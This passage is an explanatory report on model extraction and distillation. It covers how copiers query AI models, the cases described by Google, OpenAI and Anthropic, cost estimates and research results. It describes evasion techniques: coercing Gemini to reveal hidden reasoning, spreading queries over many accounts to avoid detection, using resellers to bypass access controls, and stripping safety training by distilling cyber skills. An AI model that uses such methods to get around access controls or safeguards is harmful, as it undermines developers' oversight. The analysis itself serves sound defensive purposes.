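# Model extraction beyond the frontier: how exposed small and open AI models are, and what access policies should follow

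## What model extraction is, and the forecast that it will spread to smaller models

Model extraction means querying an AI model and using its answers to build another model with some of the same abilities or, more rarely, to recover some of the original model's parameters, the numbers inside it. Anyone who can query a model and save its answers can attempt it. The large campaigns that companies and governments have described so far targeted frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Since early 2026, some security analysts, most prominently Google's, have expected extraction to spread beyond these models. If they are right, developers of smaller and cheaper models will have to think harder about what they return to users, whom they serve and whether they publish a model at all.

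### What a customer can reach

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small program that uses them to turn a prompt into text. Training sets the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and modify it, including by training away its refusals. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Customers' programs send prompts to this hosted model and receive answers through an API (application programming interface), usually for a price per token, which is a word or a piece of one.

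Some APIs also return output scores, the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, text that works through the problem before the answer, but most closed providers hide or summarise it. Customers don't see the weights through the API, but every answer is evidence of what the weights compute.

### How distillation works

The usual method of extraction is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a periodic report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and spies, describes the basic steps. The copier gives the teacher problems from some domain, collects its answers, and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights until it tends to give the teacher's answers to those problems. The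 student is normally a pretrained model that already writes fluent text, often one that the copier downloaded for free, and the teacher's answers add skill in the chosen domain.

In the simplest case the copier has only text. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with the tokens y₁, …, y_T, training lowers the quantity

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, in light of everything before it. L is large when the teacher's answer would have been a surprise to the student, and it shrinks as the student comes to expect such answers. A copier who also receives output scores can train on the teacher's whole distribution q instead of the single token it happened to write:

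L = − Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with v running over all possible tokens. Suppose a medical model answers "benign", with a probability of 0.55 on that word and 0.40 on "malignant". The text alone gives a verdict. The scores reveal a close call, and the student can pick that up from one query where it would otherwise need many similar ones.

Question-and-answer pairs are only one kind of training data. The *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes several others, most of which reveal the teacher's reasoning. Copiers ask for step-by-step reasoning along with the answer and store both. They give the teacher a draft chain of reasoning and ask for a critique, which shows how the teacher would structure the solution. They also have the teacher grade other models' work and explain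 its marks, which reveals its criteria for a good answer. A more elaborate method trains a third model, a discriminator, to distinguish the student's responses from the teacher's, and then optimises the student until the discriminator can't distinguish them. As the Forum acknowledges, all of these methods also have innocent uses, and this makes abuse hard to detect.

The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training. The copier therefore always has to pay for training as well as for access to the teacher.

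### Functional copies, recovered parameters and stolen weights

Distillation produces a functional copy. The student may have a different size and architecture from the teacher, and it resembles the teacher mainly in the areas that the copier's prompts covered. Elsewhere, its behavior depends on its earlier training. A White House memo of April 2026 reflects this limit. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described copied products that appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A model can match another on select benchmarks and still be much worse to work with.

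Parameter recovery instead tries to find the model's exact weights and other learned values. For example, a toy model that multiplies each of ten inputs by a weight, then sums the results and adds a constant, has eleven unknowns. Each query that returns an exact output gives one linear equation, so eleven well-chosen queries determine the model. A large language model has billions of weights with nonlinear steps between them, and its API returns rounded scores or plain text. No known attack recovers the whole model, though its outputs can reveal part of it.

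Stealing a model's weights requires a break-in or an insider, and it yields the complete original model with no training to pay for. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, adversaries who wanted advanced technology used to intrude on company networks, but a hosted model lets them clone selected capabilities through legitimate API access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an effort to obtain the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI says the operators manipulated their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Stronger server security would not have stopped them, because they had access as users.

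### With permission and without

Most distillation is routine. The Frontier Model Forum counts it as authorised when it happens inside one company or when an open model's licence permits it. An authorised distiller may also have far better access to the teacher than an unauthorised one, including its full probability distribution and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output. Adversarial distillation is most simply defined as distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer. The Forum describes it as working from outputs alone, often through covert or indirect access, and often in breach of the developer's terms of use or licence.

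The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, uses the term more narrowly, for large-scale extraction from American AI systems to build models for a foreign adversary or for entities subject to one. This definition fits the disputes between American and Chinese laboratories, but it leaves out a domestic company that clones a rival's specialised model, which is close to the case Google's analysts had in mind when they warned other businesses. The wider definition works better for judging how exposed a small model is, because the developer loses the same customers whatever the copier's nationality.

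Copying a model without permission may or may not be illegal. Google calls extraction intellectual property theft, but LawAI, a legal research institute, finds that the established legal categories fit it badly. Patents cover particular implementations, which distillation doesn't by itself copy. Trade-secret law requires reasonable efforts at secrecy, but anyone can obtain a public model's ordinary outputs. Much of the legal case against a copier therefore rests on the terms of use. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, warns that loose talk of "distillation attacks" could lead people to associate a broad and ordinary research method with crime.

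### Three kinds of model

"Smaller models" covers at least three different things, and a copier would have different reasons for wanting each.

Small siblings are the cheaper, faster models that a frontier developer sells beside its flagship. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A sibling may therefore have some of the flagship's abilities at a lower price per query.

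Specialised models are adapted to one field or task, often by a smaller company that has its own data and may not be an AI laboratory. CNAS notes that some of these developers use distillation tools that OpenAI and others offer to business customers. A specialised model may therefore be distilled from a frontier model with permission, and somebody else could then distil it in turn. If it is attractive to copy, that is because of the company's own data and the expertise that went into selecting it.

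Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, under a licence that may or may not restrict their use. Many flagship Chinese models are open-weight, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept their leading models proprietary. Nobody needs to extract a model they can download, but developers still distil from open models. Tom's Hardware repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used the outputs of several models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own. Whether such use needs permission depends on the licence.

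The kinds of smaller models overlap. For example, Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and released their weights, so those versions are both small siblings and open-weight models.

### What Google and OpenAI predicted

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that extraction attempts had increased over the previous year, and that it and Google DeepMind had disrupted attempts on Google's models. The group had seen no direct attacks on frontier models from the state-backed hacking teams it tracks. The extraction attempts came from private companies and researchers in many countries, and Google named none of them.

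In one campaign the report describes, operators sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, Google's flagship family of models. One instruction told the model to think in the main language of the user's input. Google classed this as an attempt to coerce Gemini into printing its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the operators wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. The company says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the internal reasoning traces.

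This is good evidence of an attempt but no evidence of a successful copy, because Google did not say how many traces leaked or identify a student model. The volume was also modest compared with later allegations. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 160 times as many.

Google's statements about whether extraction will spread vary in strength. The threat report says that a competitor could target a custom model tuned for financial data analysis to build a derivative product, and that an adversary could target a coding model to get its abilities without its guardrails. When Google Cloud presented the same report to customers, it acknowledged that the attacks were concentrated on frontier laboratories but expected them to appear elsewhere as others opened their models to customers and the public. Google's *Our new report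 details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), a post on the company blog, says other businesses with AI models will likely face extraction in the near future.

The best-known version of this forecast came from John Hultquist, the threat group's chief analyst, who told NBC News that "we're going to be the canary in the coal mine for ..." (quoted in Tangermann, *Google Says People Are Copying Its AI Without Its Permission*). Android Authority reports the reasoning from the same interview, which is that similar attempts could become more common as more businesses build custom AI systems trained on sensitive data.

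The forecast is that companies other than the frontier laboratories will face extraction attempts in "the near future", but it gives no rate or more specific date. It distinguishes models by who owns them, not by size. As worded, it covers a bank's tuned model but not the smaller, cheaper model that a frontier laboratory sells beside its flagship, and it has little bearing on open-weight models. Google named no small or specialised model that had been copied, and its example of a financial model is hypothetical. Google also sells cloud and security services to the businesses it was warning, which is some reason for caution, although few organisations are better placed to see extraction traffic.

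The canary comparison assumes that the danger Google faced will reach smaller firms, just as gas that reaches a canary will reach the miners. That assumption needs an argument. Google may have been the first to notice a general danger because it had valuable models and good monitoring. But copiers may equally have targeted Gemini because they wanted frontier reasoning, which a firm with a model tuned for insurance claims can't offer. If so, the Gemini campaign is very weak evidence about that firm's risk.

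On the same day, OpenAI described a different mechanism in a letter to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It argued that hardening one laboratory's defences is not enough, because attackers will move to the least protected provider. In the letter, which is covered in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories and described networks of unauthorised resellers that help copiers get around access controls.

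OpenAI's argument about displacement is plausible, but it applies only between models that can substitute for one another. If OpenAI shuts out a copier who wants frontier coding ability, the copier will try another frontier laboratory, or a reseller with lax checks, well before trying a small company's customer-service model. A flagship model's smaller siblings are the exception. If one retains enough of the flagship's skill and has weaker protections, it could become the least protected way to copy the laboratory's work. Whether siblings retain that much skill is an empirical question that OpenAI's argument doesn't settle.

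Seven months later, the publicly named targets were still frontier families. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges extraction from "variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini, and Grok", which could include smaller models in those families. The absence of specialised models from the named targets is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a small firm that doesn't monitor its API for extraction would have nothing to report.

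### How to judge a model's exposure

A model's exposure is how likely someone is to copy it. To assess it, we can ask what a copy is worth, what it costs to make, how well the model is defended, and what copiers have already tried.

The first three can be combined in a rough calculation. Copying is profitable when p × V exceeds C, where V is how much more a copy is worth to the copier than the best model available without copying, C is the cost of queries, training and staff, and p is the chance of collecting enough good data before the developer intervenes. A free open-weight model of similar quality pushes V towards zero, however cheap the queries. Cheaper training lowers C for every target, and good monitoring reduces p. Nobody knows these numbers exactly for any real model, but a developer can often tell which one determines whether copying its own model is profitable.

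The record of attempts is a check on the calculation. If the calculation suggests that copying small models is profitable but no cases turn up, either V is lower than it seems or the victims aren't noticing.

The harm a copy would do is a separate question from how likely a model is to be copied. A competitor's clone of a model that sorts invoices might take away one company's business without endangering anyone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group holds that extraction does not typically put ordinary users at risk, and that the danger falls mainly on developers and providers. The Frontier Model Forum worries about victims outside those groups. A student model can pick up its teacher's coding ability while learning little, if any, of its safety training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of a copier who distils a model's cyber skills and then uses the student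 for attacks that the original would have refused to assist. A model with such abilities may warrant strict access rules even if it is unlikely to be copied.

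## What a copy of a small model is worth

The best reason to doubt the forecast is that most small general models have free substitutes. Someone who wants a cheap assistant to draft emails and summarise documents can download an open-weight model. Copying a closed model of the same quality takes queries, training and some risk of a ban, and produces a model roughly as good as the free one.

The low price of small models also makes copies of them less valuable. Anyone who only wants to use such a model can pay for it, and the less the developer charges, the less a customer saves by owning a copy. The owner of a copy can also modify the model, keep data on their own machines, and carry on if the developer closes their account, but so can someone who downloads open weights. Both have to pay for hardware to run the model.

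All of this assumes that some free model is about as good as the closed one, which depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

### How far free models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The gap may have widened slightly, but laboratories release models at irregular intervals, so one month isn't much of a change.

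These figures compare the best open models with the best closed ones, and small closed models score lower than the best closed ones. If a small closed model is more than about 8 points below the closed frontier, a free model that is at least as capable overall probably already exists. That free model may be too large to run on a phone, but a copier who needs one that does can distil it into a smaller model.

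Another index gives a similar lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. On this measure, copying a closed model that scored below 51 would have offered no gain in general ability over GLM-5.2, and even a perfect copy of Claude Fable 5 would have scored only 9 points higher.

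But public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. The private results could be too low for open models, though, if testers ran them through outside hosting companies whose versions perform worse than the originals.

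Reports from commercial use are more favourable to open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (long tasks in which a model uses tools) that built Anthropic's revenue. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. If they are right, free substitutes for paid coding models are quite new.

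The lag also varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026 and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. On a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. So a closed model that is unusually good at one skill can stay ahead of open models for longer than the average lag.

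I would put the general lag somewhere between three and eight months.

 

All of these tests cover skills that many laboratories compete on. Few people benchmark models on coding hospital bills or pricing farm insurance, so a closed model could be years ahead of free ones at those tasks without affecting any index.

### How a copy loses its value

A copy reproduces the teacher as it was when the copier collected its answers, while free models keep improving. Suppose open-weight models match the teacher L months after its release. The copier starts a months after the release and needs d months to collect answers, train the student and test it. The copy is then better than every free model for at most

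L − a − d months.

Suppose copying starts one month after the teacher's release and takes two months. With a lag L of four months, the copy leads free models for one month, and with a lag of seven months, it leads for four. If free models had already matched the teacher when it came out, L is zero or less and the copy never has a lead.

A copier can stay current by sending the same prompts to each new model. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, one of the Chinese laboratories it accused, switched to a newer Claude model mid-campaign. But the copier must pay for queries and training again with every release. A large laboratory that trains new models all year may accept this expense more easily than a small company that wants one finished product.

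A skill learned from private data may keep its value longer, because rivals may need similar data to match it and some will never get that data. General progress can still reduce its value.

### Skill from data that others lack

The most direct evidence on specialised models comes from chemistry. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a specialist by training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about molecules. They then had it write out its reasoning and answers, kept the complete responses with correct answers, and trained a fresh Qwen3-8B on them. The second model received only the specialist's text and none of its weights, as it would if someone were copying the specialist through an API.

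The researchers made several specialists. They adjusted all the weights in one and only selected layers in another, which changes the model less. They also tried a larger general model, Qwen3-14B, as the teacher.

| Model | Chemistry tasks | Unrelated reasoning, maths and coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 19.3 | 42.2 |
| Student of the general 14B teacher | 25.8 | 37.3 |
| Specialist, selected layers trained | 29.6 | 44.0 |
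| Student of that specialist | 29.5 | 42.1 |
| Specialist, all weights trained | 59.7 | 33.6 |
| Student of that specialist | 40.6 | 25.2 |

Both specialists were better chemistry teachers than Qwen3-32B, a general model four times their size, which scored only 25.4 on the chemistry tasks. Its larger size was a poor substitute for the specialists' training data. The student of the strongest specialist closed just over half of the gap between the original model and its teacher. The student also became much worse at everything else, though this may not matter to a copier who only wants a chemistry tool.

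The copier doesn't need to start from the same model as the target's developer. Tu and colleagues built a specialist from Intern-S1-mini, a science model from another family, and trained Qwen3-8B on its responses. The student reached 36.9.

Copying was still easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. The researchers had the correct answers and could discard the specialist's mistakes, whereas a copier without an answer key would train on many of them. Anyone who has the questions and answers can train their own specialist and score 59.7 instead of 40.6. A copy is therefore most valuable to someone who can't get the data.

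A specialised model also has to be well ahead of free models for a copy to be worth much. In physics, the same method raised the student's score only from 90.2 to 92.8 at best, because the original Qwen3-8B already answered most of the questions correctly.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, give a rough idea of how large the lead must be. They first trained small student models on larger teacher models' worked solutions to maths problems, and in most cases the students got worse. They then chose 15 varied reasoning tasks on which the teachers, given a few examples in the prompt, beat the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Distillation helped consistently on 11 of these tasks with one pair of teachers and on 10 with another. On three tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points, it didn't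 help reliably.

The 30-point line is somewhat arbitrary, and most results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task. But a developer can run the same comparison on its own model in an afternoon. If a free model with a few good examples in its prompt does nearly as well on the developer's tasks, a copier has little to gain.

### Does a small student need a strong teacher?

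A small model might also be worth copying because it could be a better teacher than a large one. Researchers have found that a small student model sometimes learns poorly from a much stronger teacher, a problem they call the capacity gap. A copier who wants a small model might then prefer a developer's small closed model to its flagship, and would usually pay less per answer.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They made 24 teachers by combining four sizes with six amounts of training text, and used each to help train a student with 1.7 billion parameters. Among the four teachers trained on the most text, the one the same size as the student improved its benchmark accuracy the most. The gain was 4.3% relative to ordinary training, compared with 3.5% for a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, 2.8% for an 8-billion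 one, and 1.5% for a 0.7-billion one. But the two larger teachers helped more than the same-size one when the test was predicting text like the training data.

For some tasks the kind of teacher matters more than its size. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained 0.6-billion-parameter students to summarise and label news articles. Three AI judges marked the summaries against a checklist. Students of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model passed 75.1% of the checks, while students of an ordinary model of the same size passed 56.9%, about the same as the untrained student. A commercial service that used a 120-billion-parameter teacher produced a student that passed 71.0%. That student was the best at labelling, with 66.3% accuracy against 55.3% for students of the reasoning model. The service also generated extra training data, so its teacher's size may not explain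 either result.

In one mathematics experiment, a small teacher worked almost as well as a large one. *ScaleDiff* (Pei, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on solutions to 192,000 difficult problems. The student averaged 56.6% on competition-style tests when a 235-billion-parameter teacher wrote the solutions, and 55.6% when an 8-billion-parameter teacher did. That difference is well within the variation between runs on most of the tests. If the result carries over to closed models, a copier could buy answers from a cheaper, smaller model in the same family and lose very little performance.

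In other experiments, students gained more from stronger teachers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which can write several tokens at once, in *ForkLeft*. Its average gain across ten benchmarks rose with each stronger teacher, from 2.9 percentage points with the weakest of four to 4.9 with the strongest. An 8-billion-parameter student also gained more from the stronger of its two teachers.

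Kajitsuka and colleagues compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters and found that the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked. But where one teacher was far more accurate than the other, students of every size did as well or better with the more accurate one. Most of this advantage came from that teacher solving more problems and so supplying more correct examples. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved.

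These results conflict less than they seem to. The strongest teacher in the *ForkLeft* experiments had 30 billion parameters and used only about 3 billion of them for each token, so the gains may have been steady because none of the teachers was too strong. A modest teacher often seems to be good enough, especially if it gets most of the problems right. However, none of the experiments compares a closed sibling with its own flagship, the choice a copier would face.

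The larger problem for this argument is that the modest teacher can be a free model. The teachers in these experiments were open-weight models or models the researchers had trained themselves. Someone who downloads a teacher can generate as many answers as their hardware allows, with no account to lose, and lawfully if the licence permits it. They also get its output scores for every token, which many closed APIs don't provide and which both Lu and Liu's method and Liu and colleagues' method require. So the evidence for modest teachers is mostly a reason to use open ones. It makes a small closed model more attractive only if it can do something free models can't.

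### Three models compared

Someone who copied a small general assistant sold for routine office work would gain little beyond the assistant's tone and habits, because an open-weight model with an equal or higher score is available for free. Even where the free model starts out worse, a little effort can close much of the gap. In Chaganti's experiment, putting two or three examples in the untrained student's prompt raised its summary score from 56.3% to 70.2%, about three quarters of the improvement that distillation achieved. A copy would be worth more if the assistant were unusually good in a language with little text online, but such an assistant is really a specialised model.

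The value of a copy is harder to judge when a small sibling is unusually good at coding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sibling fixes 60 out of 100 software bugs, the best open-weight model fixes 50, and the sibling's own flagship fixes 75. A perfect copy of the sibling would fix 10 more bugs than the open-weight model, and a real copy would probably fix fewer. That advantage could be valuable to a company that sells coding tools, but only until an open-weight model catches up, perhaps in four to seven months.

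The copier could also target the flagship, which would supply 25% more working fixes for the same bugs. The copier could check these fixes by running the software's tests. Kajitsuka and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stronger teacher's advantage in data becomes decisive at around 30%. The flagship's advantage is smaller than that, so the sibling might teach a small student about as well for less money. If the sibling fixed only 40 bugs, its low price wouldn't matter, because the copier would do better with the free model.

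The specialised model offers the most over a free alternative. A lender, for example, might train a model on twenty years of loan applications and records of which borrowers defaulted. No open-weight model was trained on those records, and a rival can't buy them. But the rival could query the model about many made-up applicants and use the answers to train a student that imitates the lender's model, at least for the kinds of applicants it asked about. A medical model trained on a hospital group's records and its doctors' corrections could be copied in the same way. The chemistry results suggest that such a copy might capture a good part of the specialised model's advantage, although the fraction may not be the same in lending or medicine.

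However, a copy made from these products' answers would lack some of what makes them valuable. If the financial model looks up current prices or the medical one searches a private library, the copy wouldn't have that access. The rival wouldn't have the loan records either, so it couldn't easily tell which of the lender's judgements were wrong. A hospital would want evidence that a copied medical model was safe, and the copier would have to produce it without the original patient data.

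The copy would also interest few people. A frontier laboratory has little use for one lender's credit-risk model, though a direct competitor might value it highly. Google's warning to businesses with custom models is therefore most plausible when a model was trained on data that rivals want but can't get, and its answers alone reveal much of what it learned.

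## What it costs to copy a model

Copying the lender's model would make sense only if it cost the rival less than the copy was likely to earn. A copier can estimate much of the cost in advance, because developers publish their prices:

cost = N × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) + training + accounts

N is the number of queries, t_in is the average number of tokens in a prompt, and t_out is the average number in a reply. The developer charges p_in per input token and p_out per output token. The last two terms are the costs of training the student on the answers and of obtaining accounts to query from.

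The output count includes any reasoning the model does before it answers, so a copier pays for that reasoning even if the provider hides it. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) estimates what 1,000 marking requests to Google's Gemini 3 Flash would cost, with about 1,030 tokens in each prompt and only 50 in each answer. The estimate is $0.67 with minimal reasoning and $2.81 with medium effort, at which the model wrote another 716 reasoning tokens per request.

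Training is cheap if the student is small. As a rule of thumb, it takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 2.5 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A modern AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete one pass over the data in 83 hours, so three passes would cost about $500 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A student with 400 billion parameters would cost fifty times as much, about $25,000. Failed runs and engineers' salaries add to these costs, and for a small student the salaries are probably the largest expense.

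The price of accounts is harder to estimate. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, point out that a copier with a single account would have to query at a high rate to finish quickly, which the developer could easily notice. They expect serious copiers to control hundreds of accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's. If 500 accounts shared a million queries over 30 days, each would send only about 67 a day. But the copier would need payment details for all of them, or a reseller who takes a cut, and would have to replace any that the developer closed. Better detection makes accounts more expensive for copiers without raising prices for honest customers.

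### A million exchanges and twenty thousand labels

Suppose a copier wants broad ability and collects one million exchanges, with 500 tokens in each prompt and 2,000 in each answer. That makes 500 million input tokens and 2 billion output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 launched at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the prompts would cost $2,000 and the answers $40,000.

Another copier only wants to imitate a model that sorts customer complaints into categories. This copier sends 20,000 queries of 300 tokens each, and the model returns a label of at most 10 tokens for each query.

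MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026) gives current prices for Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September 2026, and Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, which are smaller models in the same family as Opus 5.5. The prices for the OpenAI and Google models below are from March. All totals cover only the queries and assume that the model doesn't write extra reasoning.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One million exchanges | 20,000 labels |
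| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $42,000 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $21,000 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | $9,375 | $5.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $0.50 / $3 | $6,250 | $3.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1,050 | $0.70 |

A copier willing to wait for answers could pay half as much for the Claude models, because Anthropic discounts queries submitted in batches. LM Market Cap's *Anthropic API Pricing* lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.05 and $0.25 in batch, so the million exchanges would cost $525.

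These totals are in line with what one large project paid. For *LLMpedia* (2026), researchers had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote about a million of them, at batch prices and with minimal reasoning. The project's total API bill, including many smaller experiments, was about $3,500.

### When the price deters

Any of these bills would be small for a large laboratory. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending models against extraction, notes that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, and $42,000 is less than 0.1% of it. Even the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged would have cost $672,000 at Opus 5.5's price and the lengths assumed above.

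A small company has less to gain from the same answers. Suppose it expects a copy of a coding model to earn $100,000 before free models match it, and thinks it has an even chance of collecting enough data before the developer blocks it. The attempt is then worth $50,000. A million answers from Opus 5.5 would cost $42,000, leaving $8,000 for training, accounts and staff, so the company would probably do better to start from an open-weight model. If the company could train the same skill on answers from Haiku 5.5, the queries would cost $1,050 and the price would no longer matter. But a model that cheap is more likely to have a free substitute.

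Token prices are too low to deter anyone from copying the complaint sorter. Even if Opus 5.5 wrote 700 tokens of reasoning before every label, 20,000 labels would cost about $308. To raise that to $10,000, the developer would have to charge all customers, including honest ones, 50 cents per label.

Some owners of specialised models can charge such prices. If the lender charged other firms $1 per credit assessment, a rival would pay $20,000 for 20,000 assessments. That may still be less than the cost of acquiring twenty years of loan records, but it could be too much for a small firm that wasn't sure the copy would work.

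### Why narrow skills take fewer queries

Pretraining already covers the language customers use, so a student copying the complaint sorter only has to learn which complaints belong in which category. A few thousand examples may cover most of the kinds of complaint it will receive. Copying a general assistant also means covering law, cookery, Python and everything else users ask about. If an assistant's work consisted of 1,000 separate tasks and each took 20,000 queries to copy, the copier would need 20 million queries. Skills overlap, so the true number should be lower, but Diao and colleagues also expect general copying to need a substantially larger budget than copying one task.

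More queries also bring diminishing returns. Diao and colleagues bound the gap between a student model's average error on its training data and on new data, and their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of queries. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many queries. Someone copying one skill can stop once the gap is small enough for that skill, but copying general ability requires reaching that point across many subjects.

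*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) is the classic demonstration. BERT was a language model that Google had released for anyone to adapt. The researchers trained versions of it for four tasks, treated them as commercial products, and tried to copy them without the original training data. They made queries from Wikipedia text, sometimes scrambled to suit the task, and trained a fresh BERT on the answers. They estimated the costs from Google's prices for similar services.

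| Task | Queries | Cost | Original's score | Copy's score | Agreement with original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
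| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | 72.7 | 84.7 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the passage task, where an answer that partly overlaps the right one earns partial credit. The simplest task needed the fewest examples. With a tenth of the queries, about 6,700, the copy judged 89.6% of sentences correctly. A copy made with the full number of queries, but using random strings of words instead of Wikipedia text, reached 90.1%. The yes-or-no task was much harder to copy. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%, so the $5 copy had learned very little.

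Even the good copies resembled the originals only on the kind of text that the task normally involves. On new queries made from Wikipedia text, the passage-reading copy's agreement with its original was only 59.2, although it had trained on queries of that kind. Such a copy is adequate for doing the original's job, but not for predicting the original's behavior on unusual inputs.

*Model Leeching* (Birch, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to a much larger commercial model, OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers gave it about 100,000 questions from the same passage-reading dataset and, after discarding errors, kept 83,335 answers. Collecting the answers took 48 hours and cost $50. The researchers then trained RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT less than a hundredth the size of ChatGPT, on most of them. On held-out questions, RoBERTa-Large matched ChatGPT's answers word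 for word 73% of the time. It gave the reference answer 75% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT.

This copy wasn't worth much as a product, because the dataset already contained correct answers written by people, and student models trained on those did about as well at the task. Birch and colleagues estimate that paying a labelling service for new answers would have cost $3,600, so the attack would be more useful for a task that nobody had labelled yet. The researchers also used the copy to prepare attacks on ChatGPT. They tested misleading passages on the copy and sent the most effective ones to ChatGPT, which raised their success rate against ChatGPT by 11%.

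Copying can be just as cheap when a model doesn't write text. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, usually to help a search engine find similar passages. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) copied commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. The queries cost about $88 and $68, and the paper put the full cost per model at under $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because both it and the copy were based on BERT. Cohere had published its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which revealed the model's link to BERT. Many specialised models start from a public model, so a copier who can guess which one may need fewer queries.

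By 2026 researchers were also trying to copy narrow abilities of general models. *JudgeStealer* (2026), for instance, is about copying a language model's ability to judge answers, which other developers could use to grade training data for their own models.

### Recovering parameters

All of these methods train a new model to behave like the old one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an attack that recovered actual parameters from commercial models. The attack relies on the last step of a language model's computation.

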